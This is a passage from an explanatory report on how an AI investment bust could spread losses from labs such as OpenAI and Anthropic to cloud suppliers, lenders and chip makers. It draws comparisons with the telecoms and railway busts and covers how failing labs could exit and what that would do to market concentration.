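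If a bust also reduced operating income by 30%, the same method would give $91 billion a year. Alphabet spent about that much on data centres and equipment in 2025, when it was already one of the largest builders in the world. It could keep building at that rate without selling shares.

Much of Alphabet's capital spending is for data centres that it can decide not to start, but Anthropic has no comparable option. Anthropic's scheduled compute payments for the year to September 2027 are $70.7 billion, while a year of revenue at the third quarter's rate would be $67.8 billion, so it would have a shortfall even with no staff costs.

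Cutting spending would also affect the two companies' sales differently. If Alphabet builds fewer data centres this year, people will still use Google's search engine next year unless a rival's AI draws them away. Technical leads are short, so a lab that stops training better models could lose customers within a year. Each round of cuts would then reduce its revenue and might force another.

A platform cannot cut back immediately, because it has signed contracts too. Amazon has $165 billion of leases that have not yet started, according to Sean, and orders for chips and power can also be hard to cancel. Alphabet's cloud division would lose some income if labs could not pay their bills. But this is unlikely to threaten a company that earns $40 billion a quarter, most of it from businesses that existed before the AI boom. The bigger risk for its shareholders is that the data centres already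 built will earn less than they cost.

Anthropic has begun to gain a little of this flexibility. Its Anthropic Direct arrangement lets it reserve space in data centres early but wait to order the chips until it knows more about how many it needs. Tully notes that chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, so waiting could save a great deal of money in a bust. But Anthropic will pay for more of the equipment itself and bear the loss if chips become cheaper.

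### Common errors

#### Reading a net loss as cash burned

Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter, but $21.9 billion of that was an accounting charge rather than cash spent. The charge was mostly on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Counting the whole loss as cash spent would wrongly imply that the company was losing $7.8 billion a month and that its September reserves would last only 17 months.

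Suppose an investor holds a note that converts into 1% of a company. If the company's value rises from $100 billion to $150 billion, the note's value rises from $1 billion to $1.5 billion, and the company must record a $500 million loss even though it has paid nothing. This kind of loss grows when investors value the company more highly, so it is almost the opposite of a warning sign. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had a net loss of more than $80 billion, yet its operations brought in cash.

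Adjusted profit can also make a company look financially stronger than it is. It does not deduct share-based pay, which dilutes existing shareholders, or the full price of new equipment in the year the company buys it. A lab that buys its own chips can therefore report a healthy adjusted profit while its cash is falling.

#### Treating every contract as debt

Anthropic may pay SpaceX $120.5 billion by 2029. But it could leave the agreement in the spring of 2027 after paying only about $20 billion from October 2026 onwards, so adding the full amount to its debts would overstate them by about $100 billion.

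Anthropic can stop paying SpaceX after 90 days' notice, but the notice period cannot begin until 2027. SpaceX has the same right to leave. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic is the unnamed customer that paid SpaceX about $5 billion in the third quarter. If so, SpaceX supplied roughly half of Anthropic's compute by cost, and Anthropic could lose it at short notice. SpaceX would be most likely to leave in a boom, when it could easily find another tenant or use the chips for Grok.

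#### Taking a month's sales times twelve as a year's revenue

AI companies often report annualised revenue, which is usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's figure reached $47 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), but its actual revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion. Both numbers are correct, because the first is a yearly rate based on sales in May and the second is a six-month total.

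While sales are growing quickly, the annualised figure is much higher than the past year's revenue and may be lower than the next year's. It is most misleading in a bust, because it assumes that the best month's revenue will continue. The flat-revenue path above makes the same assumption by multiplying a quarter's revenue by four, which is why the 30% fall is shown beside it. The date of the figure also matters when dividing a lab's commitments by its annualised revenue, because by September Anthropic's May figure was already off by about $21 billion.

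## How losses would pass from one company to another

When a lab buys less compute than it promised, its suppliers lose sales after they have already borrowed money, signed leases and ordered chips to meet the demand. OpenAI is the best example because it spends more than twice its revenue, and Microsoft and Oracle each expect it to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of compute.

### From a missed target to a cloud supplier

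Suppose OpenAI's revenue falls well short of its target, investors refuse to cover the gap, and OpenAI persuades all its suppliers to accept a third less business than it had promised them.

Microsoft would earn less but would not be in danger. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. OpenAI's own customers paid it roughly the same amount that quarter. If Microsoft lost a third of its revenue from OpenAI, or $3.3 billion a quarter, and saved no costs, its operating income would fall only 7%, from $45.9 billion to $42.6 billion. If OpenAI stopped buying altogether, the fall would be 22%.

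Microsoft could also be left with unpaid bills. OpenAI owed it $6.0 billion at the end of June, according to Microsoft's annual filing (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). That was about three months of sales to OpenAI at the year's average rate.

The backlog looks much more alarming. A company's backlog, or "remaining performance obligation", is the revenue its customers have contracted to pay for services it has not yet delivered. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog, or $281 billion. Outsiders can estimate the share in June from later figures. Microsoft (2026) reported a backlog of $678 billion, up 84% in a year, but up only 25% without OpenAI. The total a year earlier was $368 billion, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*. If none of that came from OpenAI, then:

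- other customers' backlog in June 2026 = $368bn × 1.25 = $460bn
- OpenAI's backlog = $678bn − $460bn = $218bn, or 32% of the total.

This estimate is a minimum, because every $10 billion of OpenAI contracts in the earlier total would add $12.5 billion to it. January's $281 billion would be 41% of the June total, and Microsoft attributed all of the latest quarter's backlog growth to customers other than frontier labs. OpenAI's share was therefore probably between 32% and 41%. The backlog had barely changed by the end of September, at $677 billion, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*.

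Other percentages give very different impressions of Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI. *“Around 70%” of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports an estimate of OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue. Microsoft emphasizes that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue comes from customers other than frontier labs. Both figures can be right, because AI is only part of Microsoft's cloud business. The share of total revenue best indicates how much a default would hurt now, while the share of the backlog better indicates how much growth would disappear.

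### Why Oracle is more exposed than Microsoft

Oracle's contract with OpenAI is worth $300 billion over five years, according to *Oracle Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026). If OpenAI bought a third less, Oracle would lose an average of $20 billion a year in revenue. Oracle's operations brought in $32 billion of cash in its last financial year, which ended in May.

Oracle has not yet received most of the OpenAI revenue, so it would mainly lose the income it needs to pay for data centres it is already building. Oracle had free cash flow of minus $23.7 billion that year, which implies capital spending of about $56 billion. It spent about $28 billion more in the three months to August. Dubitsky (2026), in *AI Patient Zero*, puts Oracle's debt at $135 billion, with a further $300 billion in binding leases and equipment contracts.

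| | Microsoft | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted backlog | $677bn | $664bn |
| OpenAI's part of it | About $218–281bn | About $300bn |
| Cash from operations, one quarter | $55.4bn | $23bn |
| Free cash flow, same quarter | $19.6bn | −$5bn |
| Sources | Microsoft | Oracle; Dubitsky |

The quarters in the table end in June for Microsoft and August for Oracle. Bawa (2026), in *Microsoft's OpenAI exposure matches Oracle's. Only Oracle got downgraded*, notes that Oracle has a smaller lease book than Microsoft or Meta. But Oracle is more fragile because it has much less other income to fall back on.

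The rating agency S&P reached a similar view in July, when it cut Oracle to BBB−, one notch above junk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*). It called OpenAI a key credit risk and raised its forecast of Oracle's 2027 capital spending from $60 billion to $95 billion (董, *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*). If OpenAI failed, Oracle would have empty data centres, whereas Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use much of their spare capacity themselves. S&P still expected a severe hit to those three. Another downgrade would force some investors to sell Oracle's bonds, because their rules allow only investment-grade debt.

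Traders in default insurance were more worried about Oracle than S&P was. In mid-November, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt cost about $300,000 a year, up from under $60,000 twelve months before. If bondholders would recover 40% of their money after a default, this 3% annual premium equals the expected loss when the chance of default is 5% a year (3% ÷ 0.6), or about 23% over five years. The true chance is probably lower, since insurers also charge for taking the risk. Dubitsky, an outspoken critic, argues that Oracle's rating should be six notches lower, and the insurance price at least shows that others had doubts too.

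Oracle replied on 20 November that its share and bond sales that month, together with finance from its suppliers, had fully funded the OpenAI contract (EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026)). This removes the danger that Oracle would run out of money halfway through construction. But it does not make OpenAI any more able to pay once the data centres are ready, and it leaves Oracle with more debt if OpenAI cannot pay.

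Some of Oracle's other contracts are safer. Most of the growth in its backlog in the first five months of 2026 came from customers that paid for the chips in advance or supplied their own. If such a customer left, Oracle would still lose rent on the building, but it would not have borrowed to buy the chips.

Investors have trouble checking all this because accounting rules do not require Oracle to name its customers. *Oracle, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) found that Oracle's annual report attributes a $500 billion rise in the backlog to "certain significant cloud contracts". Bondholders are suing Oracle for allegedly hiding its OpenAI risk, and a Manhattan judge has refused to dismiss the case, according to *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk* (Ehsan, 2026). The next phase of the case could force Oracle to disclose more.

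### From the cloud supplier to builders and chip makers

Cloud companies rent many of their data centres from builders, who usually finance construction with a short loan and replace it with a longer one when the building is finished. The second loan depends on lenders' confidence in the tenant. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, the builder has borrowed $8 billion, and the rent after running costs will be $900 million a year. At an interest rate of 7%, the builder pays $560 million a year in interest and keeps $340 million. If lenders become nervous about the tenant and ask for 11%, interest rises to $880 million and the builder keeps only $20 million.

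Lenders also want a margin of safety. If they insist that rent be at least 1.3 times the interest, the most they will lend at 11% is:

$900m ÷ 1.3 ÷ 0.11 ≈ $6.3bn.

The builder then has to find $1.7 billion elsewhere or default on the first loan, even though the tenant has never missed a payment. Something like this may have begun at Jupiter, an Oracle data-centre project in New Mexico. Dubitsky cites reports that its $18 billion loan was trading at 90 cents on the dollar, so a lender that sold would have lost a tenth of what it lent.

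CoreWeave, which rents out data-centre capacity, borrows against its customers' contracts and its chips. Its debt was already expensive in May 2025, well before the worries of late 2026, when it agreed to pay 9.25% a year on bonds. Microsoft was then by far its largest customer, and had provided 62% of its revenue in 2024. During 2025 CoreWeave also signed contracts worth up to $22.4 billion with OpenAI. If OpenAI got into trouble, CoreWeave could lose payments from OpenAI, and also from Microsoft if Microsoft had spare capacity and stopped renting from others.

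Data-centre builders that cannot borrow stop ordering chips. Specialist clouds and other businesses bought $47.5 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in its latest quarter. If they halved their orders and the largest cloud companies cut theirs by 25%, Nvidia would lose about $39 billion in revenue per quarter, a third of its total. It would almost certainly survive, because its quarterly net income is $65.3 billion.

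When companies go bankrupt, they sell their chips, which could lower chip prices and hurt lenders that hold chips as collateral. If a lender has lent $7 billion against chips worth $10 billion, the chips cover the loan unless their price drops by more than 30%. After a 40% drop, they are worth $1 billion less than the loan. The lender will then probably refuse to finance the next data center builder, so the loss spreads to companies that never did business with OpenAI.

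### When investors mark down their stakes

The platforms have made large paper profits on their stakes in labs, which would reverse if the labs' valuations fell. Microsoft recorded a gain of $3.2 billion on its Anthropic shares in the quarter to June 2026. Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025, equal to more than half its operating income that quarter. Alphabet's other income reached $12.8 billion in the same quarter, mostly from unrealised gains on shares in private companies.

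Now that Anthropic is listed, its share price will reveal such losses quickly. If a platform held $100 billion of Anthropic shares and the price halved, the platform might have to record a $50 billion loss, more than Alphabet's operating income in its latest quarter. But recording the loss would take no cash, so a platform that did not plan to sell the shares could still pay its bills and build data centres.

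The loss becomes dangerous when an investor has borrowed against the shares. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company and one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, reportedly had to reduce a loan secured on its OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders found the shares hard to value. If a $6 billion loan were secured on $20 billion of shares, a 70% fall would leave the shares worth only as much as the loan, and the lender would normally demand more collateral or repayment well before that. The investor might have to sell other assets to raise the money, which would push down the prices of those assets.

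### Investments that return as sales

Many of the labs' investors also sell them compute. In OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in early 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion, together as much as two thirds of the total. Critics call such deals circular because the investor's money comes back to it as revenue.

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends $8 billion of it on the chip maker's products. The chips cost $2.4 billion to make, so the chip maker reports a gross profit of $5.6 billion. It also owns a $10 billion stake in the lab. If the lab then fails, the stake becomes worthless and the chip maker has lost $4.4 billion overall. The sale was real, since the lab has the chips, but the chip maker in effect sold them for shares.

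When a chip maker invests in an AI lab that buys its chips, demand can look stronger than it is. A bank that sees the chip maker's sales growing may lend to a data-centre builder, even though the lab could not have paid for the chips without the chip maker's investment. If the lab fails, the chip maker loses a customer and its investment at the same time.

This matters less the more a lab earns from its own customers. Anthropic's revenue is well above its compute bill. In November it sold $26 billion of shares privately to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others, which is only 16% of the $166 billion it has promised to pay Google and Microsoft alone. The critics' argument fits OpenAI better, because more than half of its spending has to come from investors or its reserves.

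### Debt outside a company's own accounts

A platform can also have a data centre built without showing the construction debt as its own. A separate company borrows the money, builds the data centre and leases it to the platform. Under American accounting rules, the lease generally goes on the platform's balance sheet only when it starts. Leases that have not yet begun, such as $165 billion of Amazon's, appear in the notes instead.

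Meta used such a company for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. In October 2025 it announced a $27 billion joint venture in which funds managed by Blue Owl, an investment firm, own 80% and Meta owns 20%. Meta's first lease lasts only four years, but Meta can extend it. In return for this flexibility, Meta guaranteed investors the site's value, up to a cap, if the company leaves during the first 16 years. For example, if the guaranteed value were $20 billion and the site would sell for only $12 billion, Meta could owe up to $8 billion.

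The arrangement lets Meta leave, but leaving is most expensive in a bust, when many companies want to leave their data centres and few want to move in. The separate company's lenders, such as pension funds and insurers, carry the remaining risk. For a company as profitable as Meta, this is probably manageable. The same structure is riskier with a tenant like Oracle, because the lenders rely on Oracle's ability to pay, which depends partly on OpenAI's.

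Adding up all the platforms' obligations of this kind can mislead in the same way as adding up Anthropic's contracts. Bawa objects to treating them as "one undifferentiated $3 trillion risk", since Microsoft is much more likely than a start-up to pay its leases.

### What official bodies have estimated

In a January 2026 bulletin, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, found that companies were shifting from their own earnings to debt to pay for AI. Loans to AI-related companies from private credit funds, which lend in place of banks, had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion. These companies paid about the same interest rates as other borrowers, even though their share prices implied extraordinary growth. The economists suggested that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were expecting too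 much.

They also found that, relative to the American economy, AI investment was about as large as the shale oil boom of the 2010s and half as large as the rise in IT investment during the 1990s. That comparison is already out of date. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025 and planned to spend nearly 80% more in 2026. Their 2026 plans equal roughly 2.3% of American output, although some of the money goes abroad or pays for things other than AI.

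In the same month, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) roughly estimated that if AI companies' share prices fell moderately and borrowing became harder, global growth would be 0.4 percentage points lower than its forecast of 3.3% for 2026. That would be a slowdown, not a global recession. The scenario starts from share prices and credit conditions, and does not model how a lab's default would affect its suppliers and their lenders. A fall in share prices as large as the one after 2000 would presumably do more harm.

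A month earlier, the Bank of England had cited industry estimates that companies would spend more than $5 trillion on AI infrastructure over five years and raise about half of it from outside, mostly by borrowing. It warned that a fall in AI share prices could then cause losses on loans, which would hurt the wider financial system.

### Whether a bust would look more like 2000 or 2008

When technology shares collapsed in 2000, most of the losses fell on shareholders. In 2008, losses on mortgages and on securities built from them fell on banks that had borrowed nearly all the money they had invested. A 5% loss leaves a fund with $100 of shares and no debt $5 poorer, but it makes a bank insolvent if the bank has borrowed $96 to fund $100 of loans. The bank's lenders then lose money too, and other banks stop lending because they don't know which bank will fail next.

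In late 2026, the AI boom still looked more like 2000 than 2008. The labs relied mostly on money from shareholders, and the four platforms had huge profits from other businesses. The debt was also much smaller than in 2008, when Americans owed more than $10 trillion on home mortgages. That is many times the $200 billion of private credit in the BIS bulletin and Oracle's $135 billion of debt, even after adding the bonds that other AI companies have sold.

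A share crash could still do serious damage without any defaults. Economists often assume that households spend about 3 cents less a year for each dollar they lose on shares. At that rate, a $10 trillion loss would cut American households' spending by $300 billion a year, or almost 1% of the country's output. The fall in data-centre construction would reduce output further.

The comparison with 2008 is strongest for the companies between the labs and the lenders. Oracle, CoreWeave and the builders have borrowed heavily, several depend on the same customer, and outsiders cannot easily see who is exposed to whom. If the Bank of England's figures are right, AI companies will raise around $2.5 trillion in outside funding by about 2030, equal to a quarter of the mortgage debt of 2008. How far losses spread would then depend largely on who lent the money. A pension fund can wait years for a new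 tenant to take over a data centre, but a fund whose own investors can withdraw their money, or that has borrowed from banks, may have to sell at once.

### The reply that demand exceeds supply

Cloud companies answer these worries by saying that they cannot build fast enough to meet demand. Oracle said in September that demand for AI computing "continues to grow faster than supply", and it had signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts in three months. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, rose 48% in the year to September. The argument is that Anthropic, a bank or a drug company would take any data centres OpenAI gave up.

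If OpenAI alone cut its spending, growth on the scale of Anthropic's could replace much of the lost demand within a year or two. OpenAI would have to cut about $44 billion a year to keep its spending within its current revenue. Microsoft's backlog without OpenAI grew 25% in a year, so many other customers are waiting. Anthropic's scheduled compute payments for the year to September 2027 are about $31 billion more than its annualized third-quarter bill, although Anthropic has already arranged that compute with its own suppliers.

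However, a new tenant may pay less rent than OpenAI agreed to. If a cloud company's costs take 70% of OpenAI's agreed rent, a 30% discount leaves the company no profit with which to reduce its debts.

The reply is much weaker against a bust, because some of the demand comes from investors' money. OpenAI and many start-ups can spend more on rented compute than their customers pay them only while investors cover the difference. If investors withdrew from all of them at once, demand would drop just as the data centres ordered in 2026 were opening. This could happen despite a large backlog, because some customers could not pay for what they have promised to buy without new funding. The rent for chips on short contracts is probably a better early warning, because it can fall within weeks of demand weakening, while a five-year contract stays in the backlog until the customer renegotiates or defaults.

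## Who would survive a bust and what it would do to concentration

After a bust, fewer companies would be able to afford to develop frontier models. But a newcomer could use the cheap chips, half-empty data centres and researchers looking for work that a bust would leave behind. Economic theory mostly predicts that the richest firms come out ahead, but the results of earlier busts were more mixed.

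### Why rich firms have an advantage

A firm with enough money can survive losses that put its rivals out of business, then buy their equipment and hire their staff. For example, Alphabet could use its profits to keep building, while OpenAI needs new investment just to cover its current losses.

A rich firm may also be able to hasten a rival's failure. In Bolton and Scharfstein's *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (1990), investors cannot easily tell whether managers are using their money well, so they threaten to stop funding a firm whose results are poor. The threat disciplines managers, but it also gives rivals a reason to damage the firm's results.

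Suppose a platform can cut its AI prices at a cost of $4 billion in lost profit this year. The cut raises the chance from 20% to 70% that a lab misses its investors' target and loses its funding. If the lab closes, the platform earns an extra $10 billion in later years. The 50-point increase in the chance of closure is therefore worth $5 billion to the platform, more than the cut costs. If the lab's investors had promised to overlook one bad year, the cut might raise the chance of closure by only 20 points. It would then be worth $2 billion, and the platform would not make it. But managers who are sure of a second year's funding have less reason to be careful with the first year's. Bolton and Scharfstein find that the best contract balances the risk of inviting such price cuts against the risk of careless management.

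An attack of this kind is more likely to succeed in a bust, because investors are less patient. There is little sign of one in AI so far. OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices in 2026, but competition and falling costs explain the cuts well enough. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic and sell it compute, so they would lose money by ruining it, though Google has less reason to avoid harming OpenAI.

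Industries can shrink to a few firms even without a crash. Klepper (1996), in *Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle*, attributes this largely to large firms profiting more from research. If a project costs $100 million and saves $1 per customer, a firm with 500 million customers gains $400 million and one with 50 million loses $50 million. The large firm does the research, lowers its costs and grows, until small firms leave and new ones stop entering. If Klepper's model fits AI, a bust would mainly speed up a decline in the number of labs that would have happened anyway. But Klepper assumes that whoever pays for research keeps most of the benefit. Open-weight models weaken that assumption, because a small company can build on DeepSeek's work without paying for it.

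### The telecoms bust of 2000 to 2002

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) explains that the telecoms boom began in 1997, when new technology and new rules made future demand very hard to forecast. The forecasts proved badly wrong, and the bust began in 2000. By then companies had spent roughly $100 billion on long-distance fibre-optic networks in the United States, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010).

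| Builder | What happened to it | Where the network went |
|---|---|---|
| 360networks | Bankrupt in 2001 | Part to Bell Canada in 2004, the rest to Zayo in 2011 |
| Global Crossing | Bankrupt in January 2002 | Singapore Technologies, then Level 3 in 2011 |
| Williams Communications | Bankrupt in April 2002 | Leucadia, an investment company, then Level 3 in 2005 |
| WorldCom | Bankrupt in July 2002 | Renamed MCI, then Verizon in 2006 |
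| Level 3 | Avoided bankruptcy | Kept its own and bought its rivals' |

Buyers paid very little. According to Caslon, an Australian reference site, 360networks' transatlantic cable cost $850 million and sold for $18 million, and Singapore Technologies rescued Global Crossing for $250 million. Internet News' *Last Call For Global Crossing* reported that the state of the industry made it nearly impossible for the company to get more than pennies on the dollar.

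Sales at such prices also hurt the builders that survive. If a company wants a 10% return on an $850 million cable and spends $15 million a year on maintenance, it must earn $100 million a year. A buyer who paid $18 million for the same cable needs only $16.8 million a year for the same return, so it can charge about a sixth as much. By a widely repeated estimate, bandwidth cost about 90% less in 2004 than at the height of the boom.

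Companies with an older business did well in the end. Internet News' *Telecom Shakeout, Part II* called the Baby Bells, the regional phone companies split off from AT&T in 1984, the most likely to become dominant because their earnings were dependable. One of them, SBC, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name. Another, Verizon, bought what remained of WorldCom. The same article praised Qwest, which had bought a Baby Bell. Qwest came close to bankruptcy in 2002 and survived partly by selling its phone directory business for $7 billion, while companies that owned only fibre had no comparable business to sell.

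But the Bells did not buy much fibre when it was cheapest. The early buyers were mostly outsiders and financial investors, along with Level 3, which was losing a great deal of money. Level 3 bid for part of Global Crossing and reportedly offered $1.1 billion for Williams, according to Internet News' *Level 3 Makes Play for Williams*. It could afford to because Berkshire Hathaway and two other investors had agreed in July 2002 to put $500 million into it. So a company could survive without profits if it could still find a rich backer.

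The effect of a bust on concentration varies across parts of an industry. When Level 3 bought Global Crossing for $3 billion in 2011, it combined the largest and third-largest networks on the internet. Fortune (2011) still described long-distance data transmission as "hyper-competitive", because several companies often leased fibres in the same cable. Its count of 36,876 remaining competitors is much weaker evidence, since most of those networks were small and many were customers of the large ones. By contrast, the phone companies that served households directly merged into a few giants. An AI bust could similarly make compute cheap and competitive while fewer companies sold the best models.

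### British railways in the 1840s

The railway boom of the 1840s was far larger, relative to the economy, than the four platforms' capital spending plans for 2026, which equal about 2.3% of American output. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) cites estimates that railway construction reached 6.7% of British output in 1847. Promoters proposed an estimated 1,263 new railways in the autumn of 1845. By April 1850 railway shares had fallen 66% from their peak. Dividends fell from 7.0% of invested capital in 1847 to 2.7% by the end of 1850.

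Campbell and Turner compare the railways' expansion to a prisoner's dilemma. Each company could expect that if it did not build a line, a rival would. In 1843 the London and South Western had the only railway between London and Southampton, a journey of 80 miles. By 1850 a passenger could make most of the trip on the Great Western instead, and the whole journey was only 88 miles. Campbell and Turner calculated that the established companies would have faced even more competition if they had neither built nor merged.

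Larger railways also earned better returns in 1850. This supports the idea that size helps in a bust, but the data on returns covers only 17 companies in one year, and companies with good routes may have found it easier to grow. Odlyzko is much more critical of the boom. He argues that investors for years ignored reliable figures showing that there would not be enough traffic. Both accounts can be right, since a manager may have had sound reasons to build a line that investors should not have funded.

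Railway ownership became more concentrated. In 1850, 15 of about 180 companies held 61% of capital and took 75% of traffic revenue. By 1870 the top 15 held 80% and took 83%. Yet customers had more choice just after the crash than before the boom. The share of established companies' routes with no competition from another company fell from 85% in 1843 to 66% in 1850. The survivors had built into one another's territory, which a count of companies would not show.

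Railway building also continued long after share prices fell. Odlyzko notes that investment in 1850 was still higher than in any year before 1845, because companies preferred a small return on a finished line to none at all. AI companies would probably finish many of their half-built data centres for the same reason, which would add to the glut.

### Why chips are not like fibre

A buyer could leave cheap fibre unused for years and still have something valuable. Ten years after 360networks went bankrupt, Zayo paid $345 million for what was left of its network, according to Lexpert, a Canadian legal magazine. Chips do not keep their value as well. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, of which $8 billion is chips and other equipment that loses half its value every two years. The equipment is worth $4 billion after two years and $1.4 billion after five. Global Crossing spent almost two years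 in bankruptcy, and at that rate a similar delay would cost an AI company's creditors about half the value of its equipment. The building and its power connection would last much longer, but they are only about a fifth of the cost.

Chips are also more expensive to run. At 1.5 kilowatts and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a chip uses 12 cents of electricity an hour. Someone who bought the chip for almost nothing could rent it out for 20 cents an hour, a tenth of the $2 assumed earlier, and still cover the electricity bill. Below about 12 cents, the owner would save money by switching it off. A glut could therefore make compute extremely cheap, but probably for a few years at most, since old chips would soon use too much electricity for the work they did.

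### Ways out for a weak lab

If new funding stopped for two years, the platforms and Nvidia would almost certainly survive. Anthropic probably would too, unless its revenue fell very far. OpenAI would have to cut costs, renegotiate contracts or find a richer owner. The labs most likely to disappear are those with few customers and no older business.

A lab in trouble can sell itself while it still has something to offer. The most likely buyer is often a cloud company that already owns some of its shares. If a lab owes its cloud supplier $10 billion and cannot pay, the supplier may accept shares instead of cash and end up in control. American regulators can allow an otherwise illegal purchase if the company being bought is about to fail, could not recover through bankruptcy and has no other suitable buyer. A cloud company could more easily show that there is no other suitable buyer in a bust,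 because other bidders are short of cash too.

A large company can also hire a lab's staff and license its technology without buying the lab. Microsoft did this with Inflection in March 2024, reportedly for about $650 million, and Amazon reached a similar deal with Adept a few months later. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license the coding start-up Windsurf's technology and hired its chief executive. Another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf within days. These deals took place in a boom, when large companies were competing for researchers, who would have fewer offers in a bust.

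A company can survive bankruptcy. Chapter 11 of the American bankruptcy code lets it keep operating while a court supervises its debts, and lets it cancel many unfinished contracts. A lab with huge purchase commitments could come out with new owners, fewer obligations and the same models. Its suppliers would have claims for the broken contracts but might recover only a small part of them. However, the lab's business customers and staff may leave before the court has finished.

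#### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play fictional characters, went through two of these exits. In 2024 Google hired its founders and paid the company a $2.7 billion licence fee, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026). The remaining company was sued over the deaths of young users and settled several of the lawsuits in January 2026. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

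In December a new company called Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's platform at auction for just over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Its opening bid had been $10 million. The investment firm Octave Advisors backs the company, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million to license some of the technology and acquire certain legal claims, according to Character.ai's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Both sales still needed a judge's approval, and 42 state attorneys general had objected to the transfer of users' chats.

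The two bids together come to about 2% of what Google had paid two years earlier. Character.AI estimated its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, so its shareholders will probably get little or nothing from the auction. State officials counted more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The company says no minors' accounts will transfer, so the winning bid comes to about $1.70 for each remaining American account. The low price suggests that a consumer AI company is worth very little once its best researchers have left. But it is weak evidence about a bust, because Character.AI failed while money for AI was plentiful, and its legal troubles would have lowered the price at any time.

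#### How each exit changes concentration

The effect of a lab's failure on concentration depends heavily on who gets its customers. Suppose five labs have 30%, 25%, 25%, 10% and 10% of the market. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the measure of concentration used earlier, is 2,350. Now suppose one of the labs with 25% fails.

| What happens to the failed lab | Index afterwards |
|---|---|
| Its creditors take it over and keep its customers | 2,350 |
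| A company from outside the industry buys it | 2,350 |
| A lab with 10% buys it | 2,850 |
| It closes, and its customers join the others in proportion to their size | 3,067 |
| The other lab with 25% buys it | 3,600 |
| The lab with 30% buys it | 3,850 |

A sale to the largest lab raises the index by 1,500. Under the merger guidelines American regulators adopted in 2023, an increase of more than 100 in a market this concentrated is normally enough for them to presume a merger illegal. Making an exception to save a failing lab could do far more lasting harm to competition than letting it fail. Regulators would do better to look hard for an outside buyer, even one that offered less.

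### Whether newcomers would gain

Cheap compute would help newcomers most directly. At 50 cents per chip-hour instead of $2, the $140 million training run in the earlier example would cost $35 million. Newcomers could also hire researchers laid off by failing labs, or skip the most expensive stage of training by starting from an open-weight model. In the telecoms bust, Cogent Communications built a low-price internet network partly from the assets of bankrupt companies.

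A newcomer would still need money when investors had stopped lending to almost everyone in AI. To train a large model, it would also need thousands of connected chips in one place, though scattered second-hand chips are good enough for running small models. A platform could use the same cheap chips, or its own spare ones, to cut its prices. Newcomers would therefore be more likely to succeed by selling models that match the frontier of a year earlier than by replacing the leaders, so concentration could rise at the frontier while falling in the rest of the market.

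#### The argument that China would gain

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that Chinese companies would be among the winners. They draw on state money as well as private capital, and many offer cheap open models. If American companies raised their prices and retreated to wealthy customers and government contracts, developing countries might build their systems on Chinese models and find it expensive to switch later. Something similar happened with solar panels and mobile phones.

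Part of the argument is out of date, because it relies on language models having reached a plateau, and they improved enormously in 2026. The point about prices still holds for customers who do not need the best model. But Chinese start-ups such as Moonshot also need investors, and a crash in American technology shares would probably frighten them. If Chinese labs depend on distillation, they would have fewer new American models to copy. They also could not easily rent the idle American chips, because the November 2026 export rule restricts their use of data centres abroad. China would probably gain customers in a bust, but it is less clear that it would take the technical lead.

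### Public money

A government backstop is a public guarantee, loan, purchase or rescue that limits private investors' losses. A backstop would change which companies survive a bust, so the possibility of one already matters to lenders.

#### The remark about a backstop

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government guarantee, or "backstop", could make it cheaper to finance AI chips. After an outcry she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point, which was that government and industry should both help to build American capacity. Sam Altman said the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions.

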